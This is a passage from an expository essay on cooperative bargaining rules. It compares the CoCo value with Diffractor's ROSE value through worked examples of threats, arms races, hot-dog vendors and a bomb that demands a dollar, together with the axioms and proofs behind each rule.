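A defender of CoCo could reply that nobody is ever burned, so the rule merely moves money around. But weapons usually cost something to build. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay 20 for a device that can do the other 70 units of harm, at no further cost and on top of any other action. These are the changes in their payoffs under CoCo, with Alice's first:

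| | Bob doesn't arm | Bob arms |
|---|---|---|
| Alice doesn't arm | 0, 0 | −35, 15 |
| Alice arms | 15, −35 | −20, −20 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by arming, whatever the other does, but if both arm, the threats cancel and the players have wasted 40 units. Programs that read each other could agree not to arm, but only if the players submit them before building the devices.

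*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models this kind of waste. Players make irreversible investments in "guns", which improve their position if talks fail but leave less to share. When the players' positions are symmetric, Anbarci and colleagues find that both do best under the equal sacrifice solution, in which each gives up the same amount from the best it could hope for. Of the rules compared, the disagreement point affects this one least. They conclude that norms against threats, which can look like mere rhetoric, may reduce the cost of conflict.

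But a less sensitive rule may not be enough to prevent arming. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the analysis to players who can also gain from trading with each other. If the gains from trade are large, the equal sacrifice solution or an equal split of the surplus can support peace without arming, while Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. If the gains are small enough, the players arm under every rule considered.

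Extra players can make a threat more valuable. In *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), Neyman and Kohlberg study a value for any number of players, based on the zero-sum games between every possible group and everyone else. According to the later *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), it coincides with CoCo when there are two players. Suppose everyone gets zero unless Bob uses a device that works only once and does 60 units of harm to one other person and none to him. If Alice is the only possible victim, he collects 30 from her. If he can use it on either Alice or Carol, he collects 20 from each, or 40 in total.

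### The axiom at fault

One way to repair CoCo is to look at the axioms behind it and decide which to give up. For games without private information, Kalai and Kalai show that CoCo is the only rule that satisfies these five:

- **Pareto optimality.** The players' payoffs add up to the highest possible total.
- **Shift invariance.** Adding a constant to a player's payoff in every outcome adds the same constant to what the rule gives that player.
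- **Payoff dominance.** If one player's payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome, the rule doesn't give that player less than the other.
- **Invariance to redundant strategies.** Adding an action that is equivalent to a random mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- **Monotonicity in actions.** Gaining an extra action never hurts a player.

The proof is easy to follow in the game with Burn. Bob is never more than 100 ahead of Alice in any outcome. By shift invariance and payoff dominance, the rule can't put him more than 100 ahead either. The payoffs must add up to 80, so Bob gets at most 90. The following steps show that he also gets at least 90:

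1. Give Alice a "settle" button that produces (−10, 90) whatever Bob does. The highest total is still 80, and by monotonicity the button can't hurt Alice, so it can't help Bob.
2. Take away all of Bob's actions except Burn. By monotonicity, this can't help him either.
3. Alice now chooses between (−60, 40) and (−10, 90). Bob is 100 ahead in both, so the rule must put him at least 100 ahead. With a total of 80, he gets at least 90.
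4. Neither change helped Bob, so he must get at least 90 in the original game as well.

If Bob could do nothing but burn, Alice would be sensible to press the button. Diffractor locates the error in extending this conclusion to a Bob who has other options. We might pay a great deal to someone who had accidentally become locked into hurting us, but it doesn't follow that we should pay someone who could choose not to. Monotonicity rules out this distinction because it requires that a Bob who can do other things get at least as much as one who can't.

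Chicken gives a less contrived reason to reject the axiom. In the earlier version, each driver gets −100 in a crash, and a driver who swerves alone gets −1 while the other gets 5. If player 1's car has no steering wheel, player 2 should swerve, and player 1 gets 5. If player 1 then gains the ability to swerve, the game becomes symmetric, and a fair rule has them toss a coin for an average of 2 each. The extra action lowers player 1's payoff by 3, which doesn't seem unreasonable.

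CoCo avoids the drop by giving player 1 only 2 in both cases. Even when player 1 can't swerve, CoCo counts player 2's threat to crash, which would hurt both drivers equally, so player 1 has to pay player 2 three units to swerve. One reader of Diffractor's post defended this, arguing that players are free to choose any policy, and that a policy of going straight if talks fail may earn the most because it makes talks succeed. This works if player 1 responds to the policy. If player 1 can't or won't pay, player 2 is committed to losing 100 instead of 1.

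Kalai and Kalai make a stronger case for monotonicity. Two neighbours share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. It seems fair for one to water and the other to pay them 2, so that each gets 3. But if one neighbour's sprinkler broke and the rule expected the other to water without compensation, the neighbour with the broken sprinkler would get 5. Each would then have a reason to break their own sprinkler first.

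So a rule without monotonicity may reward players for destroying their own options rather than for acquiring threats. The missing steering wheel is harmless only if nobody removed it on purpose, and a payoff table doesn't show why an action is missing. Kalai and Kalai concede that the answer depends on the context. If one neighbour owns the lawn and the other only enjoys looking at it, they think it may be unfair for the owner to demand payment for watering it.

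Monotonicity is the right axiom to give up, because dropping any of the others would be hard to justify. Without payoff dominance, for example, the axioms would allow the equal split over maximin payoffs, which rewards threats even more than CoCo does. A replacement rule should still not reward players for sabotaging themselves.

### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor first suggests keeping the equal split but changing the fallback. Under CoCo, a player may choose a fallback strategy just because it hurts the other player. Diffractor would instead require the fallback strategies to form an equilibrium, so that each is a best response to the other if talks fail. If one player then walks out, the other will still want to carry out its fallback.

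In the original Selfish and Helpful game, this makes no difference. Bob's best action without a deal is Selfish, and splitting the gain over that outcome gives (25, 55), as before. It matters if Bob acquires a version of Burn that lowers his own payoff by one unit. He gets 89.5 under CoCo but still gets 55 under the new rule, because he would never choose to burn if talks failed.

Diffractor recommends using correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and neither gains by deviating. Programs that can agree on a joint plan can presumably agree on a joint fallback. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one.

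A game can have many such equilibria. In Chicken, one equilibrium has player 1 go straight and player 2 swerve, which gives (5, −1). This already achieves the highest possible total, 4, so the rule has no gain left to split and leaves the payoffs unchanged. The reverse equilibrium gives (−1, 5), and a coin toss between the two gives (2, 2). Every division between the two extremes has an equilibrium that supports it, so the players are back to arguing over the whole range.

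The original Burn action causes the same problem. Burn and Selfish both give Bob 40, so both are best responses and either can be the fallback. Depending on which one the players use, Bob gets anything from 55 to 90, so the rule can reward a truly costless threat. If burning gave Bob a cent less than Selfish, he would end up with 55, and if it gave him a cent more, Burn would be the only equilibrium and he would end up with about 90. The ROSE value, a later rule that ignores costless threats, avoids such jumps.

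One of Diffractor's readers suggested bargaining over the fallback, in the hope that each round would leave less to argue about. If Alice and Bob settled halfway between the two extremes, they would get (7.5, 72.5). That would end the argument, but Bob would still gain 17.5 from having Burn. Another suggestion was to set the fallback to whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. That is hard to observe if the players always reach a deal, so the rule would have to be based on the assumption that talks sometimes fail, with the fallback estimated from those cases.

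With more than two players, it isn't clear what a group could earn by itself. The players outside the group might act as a single opponent or each pursue their own interests, and either assumption can lead to many equilibria. *On the difficulty of extending the coco value* (2019) shows that CoCo's axioms contradict each other for more than two players if one adds a mild axiom about dummy players, who contribute nothing.

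Another objection to equilibrium fallbacks is that agents would change their preferences before bargaining to move the fallback. If Bob came to get just one cent's worth of enjoyment from burning, Burn would become his best response and he would gain about 35. The reader who raised this objection didn't consider it very strong, because CoCo doesn't guarantee honesty either. If Bob didn't have the Burn option but persuaded Alice that Selfish was worth 60 to him instead of 40, both rules would give him 65 instead of 55, and he would never have to choose Selfish.

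The reply seems correct but incomplete. Under CoCo, Bob gets 90 as soon as he owns Burn, while an equilibrium fallback can at least require him to want to use it. But that requirement is easy to meet if agents can change what they want, as the designers of programs often can.

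## A rule that ignores costless threats

Under CoCo, the option to burn is worth 35 units to Bob even though he never uses it. Diffractor's equilibrium fallback removes this advantage only if Bob would rather not burn, and even a slight preference for burning restores it. In September 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value (Random-Order Surplus Extraction), a rule under which agents gain nothing from costless threats. Like CoCo, it needs side payments.

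### When only Bob can act

The rule is simplest when Bob is the only player with a choice to make and Alice can do nothing except pay him. Left alone, Bob would choose whichever action gives him the most. Alice asks him to choose the action with the highest total instead, and pays him just enough to make up what he loses by it. If T is the highest total and M is the most Bob could get without her money, then

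Bob gets M, and Alice gets T − M.

In the game from the last section, Selfish gives Alice 10 and Bob 40, while Helpful gives Alice 50 and Bob 30. So T is 80, M is 40, and each player ends up with 40. Bob is Helpful, and Alice pays him 10. (She should really add a cent, so that he has a reason to accept.)

Bob now gains the Burn action, which leaves Alice with −60 and Bob with 40. The highest total is still 80 and Bob's best payoff is still 40, so each player still gets 40.

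The rule also responds gradually to changes in what Bob wants. If he came to enjoy burning, so that Burn was worth 41 to him, he would get 41 and Alice 39. Diffractor proved that, for ROSE in general, a small change in the players' payoffs changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change.

### Why no other rule will do

Many ways of dividing the 80 would ignore Burn, but in games where only Bob acts, the only rule that satisfies five axioms is the one that gives Bob exactly his selfish maximum.

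Two of them, Pareto optimality and redundancy invariance, also appear in Kalai and Kalai's list for CoCo. A third, action monotonicity, requires that Bob never lose by gaining an action. It is weaker than their version because it covers only Bob. Maximin dominance requires that each player get at least its maximin payoff, which is the same as the test of whether the rule is worth joining.

The fifth axiom, threat resistance, is the new one. Suppose every player has buttons that destroy their own or anyone else's utility. Pressing a button uses no resources, and a player can do it alongside any other action. Threat resistance requires that adding these buttons leave everyone's share unchanged. Diffractor explained to a reader that the buttons can have any finite strength and need not be equally strong, so the axiom applies even if Bob has a powerful button and Alice has none.

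The proof starts with an easier game and turns it into the original one:

1. Replace Selfish and Burn with a single "deal" button that gives both players 40, and let Bob keep Helpful. Alice now gets at least 40 whatever Bob does, since nobody can make her pay. Bob can guarantee himself 40 with the deal button. The highest total is 80, so by maximin dominance and Pareto optimality each player must get exactly 40.
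2. Give Bob buttons that destroy utility. By threat resistance, each player still gets 40.
3. Give Selfish and Burn back to Bob. He could already produce the same results by pressing the deal button and then destroying 30 or 100 units of Alice's payoff. By redundancy invariance, each still gets 40.
4. Take away the deal button and the destructive buttons. This leaves the original game. Bob has lost actions, so by monotonicity he gets at most 40. He can still choose Selfish, so by maximin dominance he gets at least 40. The total is still 80, and Alice gets the other 40.

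The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Any action that gives Alice less than T − M also gives Bob no more than M, so he could always have imitated it by pressing the deal button and destroying something. The proof doesn't assume that the rule responds smoothly to small changes, and Diffractor remarked that this continuity "just happens to appear".

CoCo satisfies the other four axioms in these games, so only threat resistance rules it out. Anyone who dislikes that result has to reject an axiom, and there is a case for rejecting threat resistance. A reader gave the example of a baker who has already made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Both options cost him nothing, so his selfish maximum is zero and Alice pays him a cent. The reader asked how an honest baker is supposed to make a profit that way.

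This follows directly from the axiom. Throwing the bread away has the same effect as handing it over and then destroying Alice's enjoyment of it, so the rule treats a refusal to give as a costless threat to harm. The two look the same in a payoff table because utility has no natural zero against which to judge whether Alice is being hurt or merely not helped.

The reader's own remedy was for the baker to phone Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, the baker gets zero from not baking and −1 from baking unpaid, so Alice must pay him $1.01. If she has only an even chance of wanting bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. Either way, the baker covers his costs but has an expected profit of only a cent.

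The answer changes if the game includes haggling. Suppose the bread is worth $4 to Alice, both players name a price, and the bread changes hands only if the prices match. The general ROSE formula, which allows both players to act, then sets the price at $2. So the baker gets either half the gain or practically nothing from the same sale, depending on whether the game lets him insist on a price. The uniqueness proof is sound, but it doesn't determine which of these games the players are in.

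### Taking turns to move first

If Alice can act too, neither player has an obvious selfish maximum any longer, because how much each can get depends on what the other does. In Chicken, for example, two drivers crash if both commit to going straight, each assuming that they move first and the other responds.

Diffractor's solution is to let each player move first in turn and average the results. The player who moves first has the *initiative*. It chooses a strategy and offers a payment, and it assumes its opponent will simply maximise its own payoff in response.

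The hot-dog vendors from the last section show how this works. These are their daily earnings, with vendor 1's first:

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Suppose vendor 1 has the initiative and goes to the beach. Vendor 2 would then earn $100 at the beach and $80 at the airport, so it would choose the beach. Vendor 1 pays it $20 to go to the airport instead. Vendor 2 still ends up with $100, and vendor 1 keeps $580.

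This $580 is the *extractable surplus* of vendor 1's strategy. It is the highest total that the second player's responses could produce, here $680, minus the most the second player could earn for itself, here $100. If vendor 1 went to the airport instead, the extractable surplus would be only $240. Vendor 2's best response would be to go to the beach, which produces both the highest total, $440, and vendor 2's highest payoff, $200.

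Now suppose vendor 2 has the initiative. If it goes to the beach, vendor 1 could earn $300 by joining it there. The highest total is $440, which vendor 1 must go to the airport to achieve, so vendor 2 can extract $440 − $300 = $140. If vendor 2 went to the airport instead, it could extract only $80.

But with vendor 2 at the beach, the pair earn $240 less than they could. Vendor 1 therefore counters by offering vendor 2 the $140 it was able to extract, plus a cent, if it goes to the airport and leaves vendor 1 the beach. The total rises to $680, and vendor 1 keeps the rest, just under $540.

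| Who has the initiative | Vendor 1 gets | Vendor 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | 580 | 100 |
| Vendor 2 | 540 | 140 |
| Average (the ROSE value) | 560 | 120 |

Under ROSE, vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $40 to stay at the airport. The CoCo payment was $160, which left vendor 2 with $240, more than it could earn anywhere in the table. ROSE never gives a player more than its highest payoff in the original game. Diffractor was unsure whether this property is desirable, because a player who can help others enormously with little benefit to itself might deserve a large reward.

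In general, let E₁ be the most that player 1 can extract when it has the initiative, and E₂ the most that player 2 can extract. The player with the initiative gets what it can extract, and the other gets the rest of T. Averaging the two games gives

player 1 gets ½T + ½(E₁ − E₂),

player 2 gets ½T − ½(E₁ − E₂).

This resembles the CoCo formula but has a different second term. CoCo uses the value of a contest in which each player tries to get further ahead of the other, whereas here each player's score is what it could persuade the other to hand over. If Alice has no choices to make, E₁ is T − M and E₂ is M, and the formula reduces to the rule for games where only Bob acts.

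Economists have long studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy before a follower responds. *Incentive Stackelberg Mean-payoff Games* (2015) lets the leader also pay followers, in games where players care about their long-run average payoffs. It proves that such a leader never does worse than one who can only commit, who in turn never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. Vendor 1 would get no more from commitment alone than the $300 it gets in the Nash equilibrium, but it would get $580 if it could also pay. ROSE gives each player that power half the time.

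The players may also randomise, and the second player sees the first player's probabilities but not the action it takes. Suppose Alice says "heads", "tails" or "pass", and Bob says "heads" or "tails". Alice gets 0.5 for passing, 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and Bob gets the negative of Alice's payoff. Bob can guarantee himself an average of −0.5 by tossing a coin, because Alice then can't average more than 0.5. If the second player could see the first player's actual word rather than just the probabilities, Alice would get 0.5 when she went first and 1 when she went second. Bob would then average −0.75, which is less than he can guarantee himself, so the rule would not be worth joining for him.

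### Why the second player only responds

Before Alice moves, Bob, the second player, could adopt a policy for responding to her. She would then have to take the policy into account, so Bob would in effect have moved first. Alice could reply with a policy for responding to policies, and so on without end. Diffractor argues that at the higher levels everyone arrives at the same policy, which is to hurt the opponent as much as possible unless it gives in completely. The lowest level, where one player moves and the other maximises its own payoff, is the only one where neither player attempts extortion.

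ROSE therefore stops at the lowest level. That choice is sensible if the aim is to remove threats, but the argument does not show that self-interested programs would make it too. A program's text is a policy for responding to other programs, so the programs in a program game are already one level up. Diffractor left open whether the ROSE value follows from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

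The case for the rule with two actors therefore rests mostly on its good properties, which are weaker support than the uniqueness proof for one actor. Diffractor at first had no proof that ROSE was the only threat-resistant rule for two actors, then found one by copying the earlier argument. That proof needs less obvious axioms, and Diffractor wasn't entirely satisfied with it.

### Why a burn button earns nothing

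Threat resistance still holds with two actors. Suppose vendor 1 acquires a device that can cost vendor 2 $50 wherever vendor 2 goes, at no cost to vendor 1. If vendor 1 has the initiative, it could go to the beach and use the device. The highest total would fall from $680 to $630 and vendor 2's best payoff from $100 to $50, so vendor 1 could extract $630 − $50 = $580, the same amount as without the device.

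The device also doesn't help when vendor 2 has the initiative. Vendor 2 must compensate vendor 1 for what vendor 1 could earn by acting in its own interest, which is $300 with or without the device, so the payoffs stay at $560 and $120. Under CoCo, the device would earn its owner $25.

A costless threat fails because it harms its victim equally whether or not the victim cooperates. The threat lowers the bribe the victim would accept, but it also reduces the gain from bribing it by a corresponding amount. These effects don't cancel out when a threat spares a victim who gives in, and ROSE rewards such conditional threats to some extent.

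This also ends the arms race from the last section. Under ROSE, a device changes neither player's share, so whoever buys one loses the 20 units it cost.

ROSE does reward Bob for having a weapon that would enrich him. Suppose only Bob can act, and he adds Steal, which gives Alice −20 and himself 70, to his original choices of Selfish and Helpful. His selfish maximum rises from 40 to 70, so ROSE gives him 70 without his having to steal, and leaves Alice with 10. The guns in Anbarci and colleagues' model are closer to this kind of weapon, because they improve their owner's position if talks fail.

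ROSE avoids Kalai and Kalai's argument that CoCo is the only reasonable rule because, with two players, it satisfies only four of their five axioms. Diffractor proved three of these and thought the fourth likely. The fourth is payoff dominance, which requires that a player who is ahead in every outcome not get the smaller share. For two players, it follows quickly from the formula. Suppose Alice's payoff is at least as high as Bob's in every outcome. When Bob has the initiative, he must leave Alice at least what she would get under the plan he proposes, so he extracts no more than his own payoff from that plan. If Alice had the initiative and played her part of the same plan, a self-interested Bob would get at least that payoff. Since Alice is never behind, she would get at least as much as Bob, so she can extract at least as much as he could.

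ROSE gives up monotonicity, the axiom that an extra option can't hurt the player who gets it. The argument for CoCo relied on this axiom in its first step, which gave Alice a "settle" button that produced (−10, 90) whatever Bob did. Under ROSE, the button lowers Alice's average payoff from 40 to 15. If she has the initiative, she ignores the button and each player gets 40. If Bob has the initiative, he commits to Burn, and Alice's best response is to press the button, which gives her −10 and him 90. The button hurts her because it gives her a way to surrender, which turns Burn into a conditional threat.

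### Two self-serving ideas of fairness

ROSE can also be seen as a form of capping. Suppose each vendor decides that the fair outcome is the one in which it has the initiative. Vendor 1 thinks that vendor 2 deserves $100, and vendor 2 thinks that vendor 1 deserves $540. If each refuses to let the other have more than this, they end up at ($540, $100), as they would under Armstrong's version of Yudkowsky's scheme. Their combined payoff is $40 below the highest possible total. They treat this outcome as their disagreement point and split the missing $40 equally, which gives ($560, $120), the ROSE value.

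Under this reading, nobody chose the rule's disagreement point in order to hurt the other side. Each vendor is biased towards itself, but destroys value only to stop the other from getting more than it supposedly deserves.

The last step, however, is hard to reconcile with the purpose of capping. A reader of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* noted that a capped outcome leaves room for improvement, so the players can keep negotiating, which makes blackmail possible. In the vendors' case, if vendor 1 claims that vendor 2 deserves only $80, the capped outcome is ($540, $80). The missing amount is now $60, and splitting it gives ($570, $110). Vendor 1 gains $10 by skewing its claim, whereas it would have gained nothing under a cap alone.

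ROSE avoids this by fixing the claims in advance. It calculates each player's cap from the game, and neither player may adjust it. This works if both players have accepted the rule, but then they don't need to cap each other.

### How the rule does on the four tests

The two-player rule is worth joining because it gives each player at least its maximin payoff. A player with the initiative can guarantee itself this much by playing its maximin strategy and asking for nothing more. When the other player has the initiative, that player must leave the first at least what the first could get by responding selfishly, which is never less than the first's maximin payoff. The average of the first player's payoffs in the two games is therefore no lower.

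Tennenholtz's folk theorem implies that the rule is also stable when every agent uses it. But in the game with Selfish and Helpful, its stability depends on that extra cent. Bob can get 40 by himself whatever Alice's program does, so she cannot punish him for abandoning the rule.

This becomes more serious when Bob uses another rule. Suppose he has Burn, insists on the 90 that CoCo would give him, and burns if Alice refuses. Alice's ROSE program offers him 40, which is also what he gets by burning, so he neither gains nor loses by making the demand, but Alice ends up with −60. This is the weakness of a zero penalty again, and Alice can't fix it by raising the penalty because she can't push Bob below 40. In other games, a player can combine ROSE with a cap, which makes skewed demands unprofitable as long as nobody splits the leftovers afterwards. The cap would protect most other rules equally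 well. ROSE is safe against players who use other rules only when it has a cap and the other player has something to lose.

This rule improves on CoCo by giving agents no reward for preparing costless weapons, but it gives Bob more to gain from overstating what he would get without a deal. If he persuades Alice that Selfish is worth 60 to him instead of 40, his share rises by 20, because she must match his whole claim. Under CoCo, the same lie would raise it by only 10.

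Giving up monotonicity also has a drawback. Take the two neighbours from the last section, where whoever waters the shared lawn alone gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both can water, ROSE gives each of them 3. Suppose neighbour 1's sprinkler is broken. Only neighbour 2 can act, and its selfish maximum is 1, from watering the lawn. So neighbour 2 waters the lawn without compensation, and neighbour 1 gets 5 instead of 3. CoCo gives each of them 3 in both cases.

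When neighbour 1 moves first, it gets 5 by declining to water, whether or not its sprinkler works. Diffractor proved more generally that a player who moves first never loses by having an extra action. The broken sprinkler matters when neighbour 2 moves first. If neighbour 1's sprinkler works, neighbour 2 can decline to water and leave neighbour 1 with 1, but if it is broken, neighbour 2 has to do the watering.

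Each neighbour would therefore give up as much as 2 units to have a broken sprinkler, provided the other's still works. If both break their own, nobody can water the lawn and they both get nothing.

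## Where the threat-resistant rule gives way

Diffractor first worked out the ROSE value for two players who can pay each other. The obvious way to extend it to larger groups produces a rule under which some players would refuse to take part.

### A bomb that wants a dollar

The usual way to divide a total among many players is the Shapley value. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to what the group can earn when it joins, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. Suppose a boat owner can earn 60 with the help of one or both of two sailors, and any other group earns nothing. The owner adds 60 except when joining first, which happens in two of the six orders, so the owner's Shapley value is 40. Each sailor adds 60 only in the one order where that sailor joins right after the owner and before the other sailor, so each sailor's value is 10.

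In a game, what a group can earn depends on what everyone else does. Diffractor first treated the group and everyone else as two big players and divided the total between them using the two-player ROSE value. Neyman and Kohlberg's value for many players is built the same way, but uses CoCo instead of ROSE.

The recipe works well for CoCo. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) lists the five axioms that single out Neyman and Kohlberg's value. The first four are that the payoffs add up to the highest total, equivalent players get equal amounts, a player with no influence gets nothing, and the value of two independent games is the sum of their values. The fifth concerns the balance of threats between groups. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) proves a similar theorem for games that move between states as the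 players act, and shows that the value is also individually rational, meaning no player would do better alone.

With ROSE, the recipe loses this last property. Diffractor's counterexample is a group house with a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar into it. The bomb counts as a player and gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so its maximin payoff is 0. Say three residents each get 10 if the house survives and 0 if it doesn't. The highest total payoff is then 30 − 1 = 29.

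What the bomb adds to a group depends on when it joins:

- If it joins first, it adds 0, which it can get by exploding.
- If it joins after one or two residents, it adds −1. Before it joined, it was on the other side with at least one resident, and that side would have stopped the explosion for its own sake. Now the group has to bear the cost.
- If it joins last, it adds 0. The three residents already had to compensate it for not exploding, which left them with 29, and the four together also get 29.

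The bomb's Shapley value is the average of 0, −1, −1 and 0, which is −0.5. The residents therefore pay it 50 cents. This is less than the dollar needed to stop it from exploding, so it explodes. A larger group of residents would offer even less, because the bomb is more likely to join in the middle. Nine residents would offer only 20 cents.

### Ranking the players

Diffractor found a fix shortly before publishing the rule. The new version drops the Shapley value but keeps the idea of a random order, hence the name Random-Order Surplus Extraction.

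The players receive a random ranking, from most initiative to least. The lowest-ranked player responds in its own interest to what the others do. The player above it anticipates this and offers it just enough to make it cooperate. The next player up anticipates both of them, and so on to the top. Each player gets what it adds to the group of players ranked above it, and its ROSE value is the average of this amount over all rankings.

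This closely resembles the Shapley value, except that a group's earnings depend on how its members are ranked. The bomb can demand its dollar from the player next to it in the ranking, even if both belong to the same group. The resident just above the bomb pays, or the one just below if the bomb is at the top. The bomb therefore ends up with 0 in every ranking, and each resident pays a third of a dollar on average.

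| Rule | Bomb is paid | Bomb ends with | Each resident ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo for many players | 10.50 | 9.50 | 6.50 |
| Two-player ROSE with Shapley values | 0.50 | −0.50 | 9.83 |
| ROSE with random rankings | 1.00 | 0 | 9.67 |

CoCo pays the bomb more than ten times what it needs, because exploding would cost the residents so much.

Diffractor proved that the repaired rule gives every player at least its maximin payoff in every ranking, and that the payoffs add up to the highest possible total. The costless destructive buttons from the last section still don't change anyone's share. Identical players get the same amount, and a player who has no effect on the game gets nothing. Small changes in the payoffs have only small effects, although the bound on them probably grows exponentially with the number of players.

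The rule is hard to compute. Ten players can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, and each ranking requires a long chain of nested calculations. Diffractor suggested averaging over a random sample of rankings, but that would still require a fast way to solve the game for a single ranking, which Diffractor left as an open question.

### Threats that spare the obedient

ROSE ignores destructive buttons, but it does reward conditional threats, which spoil only the replies that the threatener dislikes.

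In the earlier game, Bob chooses between Selfish (10 for Alice, 40 for himself) and Helpful (50 for Alice, 30 for himself), and ROSE gives each player 40. Suppose Alice acquires a device that reduces Bob's payoff by 10 if he is Selfish and has no effect on it if he is Helpful. Using the device does not reduce her own payoff.

If Alice has the initiative, she switches the device on. Bob can then get no more than 30 by being Selfish, so he is willing to be Helpful without being paid, and Alice keeps the full 50 instead of 40. If Bob has the initiative, the device makes no difference, because using it would not raise Alice's payoff. Each still gets 40. The average is 45 for Alice and 35 for Bob, so the device raises Alice's average payoff by 5 units.

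Once Bob prefers to be Helpful, lowering his payoff for being Selfish even further changes nothing, so a device that could reduce it by 1,000 units would also earn Alice only 5. Her gain is limited because her highest payoff in the game is 50 and she benefits from the device only when she has the initiative.

The bounded gain can still be enough to start an arms race. Suppose each of the two hot-dog vendors can buy a device that ruins the other's trade at the beach but not at the airport. With the initiative, vendor 1 can now send vendor 2 to the airport without paying it, and keeps $600 instead of $580. Vendor 2 can likewise drive vendor 1 away from the beach, which raises what vendor 2 can extract from $140 to $200. These are the resulting ROSE values, before the cost of the devices, with vendor 1's first:

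| | Vendor 2 doesn't buy | Vendor 2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 doesn't buy | 560, 120 | 530, 150 |
| Vendor 1 buys | 570, 110 | 540, 140 |

The device is worth $10 to vendor 1 and $30 to vendor 2, whatever the other vendor does. If it costs less than $10, both will buy one, although together they gain nothing. ROSE therefore passes the test of no reward for preparation only if players cannot prepare conditional threats.

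When both vendors are armed, the payoffs are the average of those from vendor 1's favourite outcome and those from vendor 2's. Diffractor expected that, in general, ROSE would come close to a coin toss over who wins outright if both players became skilled at spoiling each other's unwelcome replies.

### When a threat is a fair claim

One of Diffractor's readers questioned whether a bargaining rule should resist these threats at all. Suppose Bob can steal Alice's gold, but she can defend it. Her defence makes one of his options worse without changing the others. The reader thought it unreasonable for Bob to ignore her defence and try to steal the gold anyway.

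Suppose the gold is worth 10 to Alice and 12 to Bob, who can make better use of it. If Alice has no defence, Bob's selfish maximum is 12, so ROSE gives him 12 and her nothing. She might install a lock, which protects the gold, or a trap, which lowers a thief's payoff by 20 but doesn't protect the gold.

| Alice's defence | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 |
| Trap | 5 | 7 |
| Lock | 10 | 2 |

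With the lock, Bob takes the gold and pays Alice the 10 it was worth to her, which the reader thought fair. The trap is a purely conditional threat, since Alice gains nothing by hurting Bob once the gold is gone. ROSE gives the trap half the effect of the lock.

A rule that ignored all conditional threats would treat the trap as worthless and leave Alice with nothing. Most people would object, but only because they think of the gold as hers. The payoffs don't record who owns what, so a rule based only on payoffs cannot distinguish a burglar's threat from a householder's.

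Diffractor nevertheless kept looking for a more resistant rule. In a later comment, Diffractor described a candidate that had seemed "threat-resistant in a dramatically stronger sense than ROSE" but turned out to have the same weakness. Diffractor wrote that a second candidate "provably evades the conditional-threat issue" but still needed a lot of work. Neither the second rule nor its proof seems to be public, so nobody else can yet check the claim or test the rule on Alice's trap. Diffractor's later posts are on other subjects, including decision theory and robust optimisation.

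The baker from the last section, who gets a cent for bread he has already baked, has a similar complaint. If a rule rewards nothing done before bargaining starts, it discourages useful preparation as well as threats. A baker who expects a cent won't spend $1 on ingredients, even if Alice values the bread at $4, so the two of them lose a possible gain of $3.

Ordering in advance helps, but it may leave a dispute over who should pay. Suppose that when Alice orders, she is equally likely to end up valuing the bread at $4 or at 80 cents. The baker needs $1.01 on average. If Alice pays at most 80 cents when she values the bread at 80 cents, she must pay at least $1.22 when she values it at $4. The reader who raised this example noted that each possible Alice would prefer to pay less than her share.

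### Several answers when nobody can pay

ROSE calculates what each player can extract from the other, which requires a common unit. If the players can't make side payments, Diffractor takes an exchange rate from a point on the Pareto frontier. The rate is the slope there, which is how much utility one player must give up for the other to gain a unit. Diffractor converts the payoffs at that rate, calculates the ROSE value as if payments were possible, and converts the result back. The result is usually a pair of payoffs that the players can't reach. If it is the same point that set the rate, that point is a *ROSE point*.

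In a bargaining problem, let U₁ and U₂ be the most each player can get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff, and let a₁ and a₂ be the exchange rates. A point on the frontier is a ROSE point if

a₁(U₁ − u₁) = a₂(U₂ − u₂).

Measured in the imaginary currency, both players then fall equally far short of the most they could hope for.

In the lopsided problem from the first section, player 2 loses half a unit for each unit that player 1 gains, so a₁ is 1/2 and a₂ is 1. U₁ and U₂ are both 1, and the only ROSE point is (1/2, 3/4). This is better for player 2 than either the Nash solution, (1, 1/2), or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (2/3, 2/3).

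An advantage of ROSE points is that they often don't move when disagreement is made worse. Suppose player 2 acquires a device that would reduce player 1's payoff by two units if talks failed. The Nash solution moves to (0, 1), where player 1 gets nothing, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (0.4, 0.8). The ROSE point stays at (1/2, 3/4), because the device doesn't change the best deal either player could hope for. The disagreement point matters only when it limits what a player can ask for. If player 1 could get 0.4 without a deal, player 2 could ask for at most 0.8, and the ROSE point would move to (0.7, 0.65).

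Some problems have more than one ROSE point. One example is the symmetric problem from the discussion of meta-bargaining, whose frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 0). The point (2/3, 2/3), which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose, is a ROSE point, but so are (1/2, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/2).

All ROSE points are at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who chooses the deal, provided the winner must leave the loser its disagreement payoff. In this problem, the coin toss gives each player an average of 1/2. The general reason is geometrical:

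1. Draw the line through a ROSE point whose slope matches the exchange rate. No feasible deal lies beyond this line.
2. By the equation above, the ROSE point is halfway between the point where the line reaches U₁ and the point where it reaches U₂.
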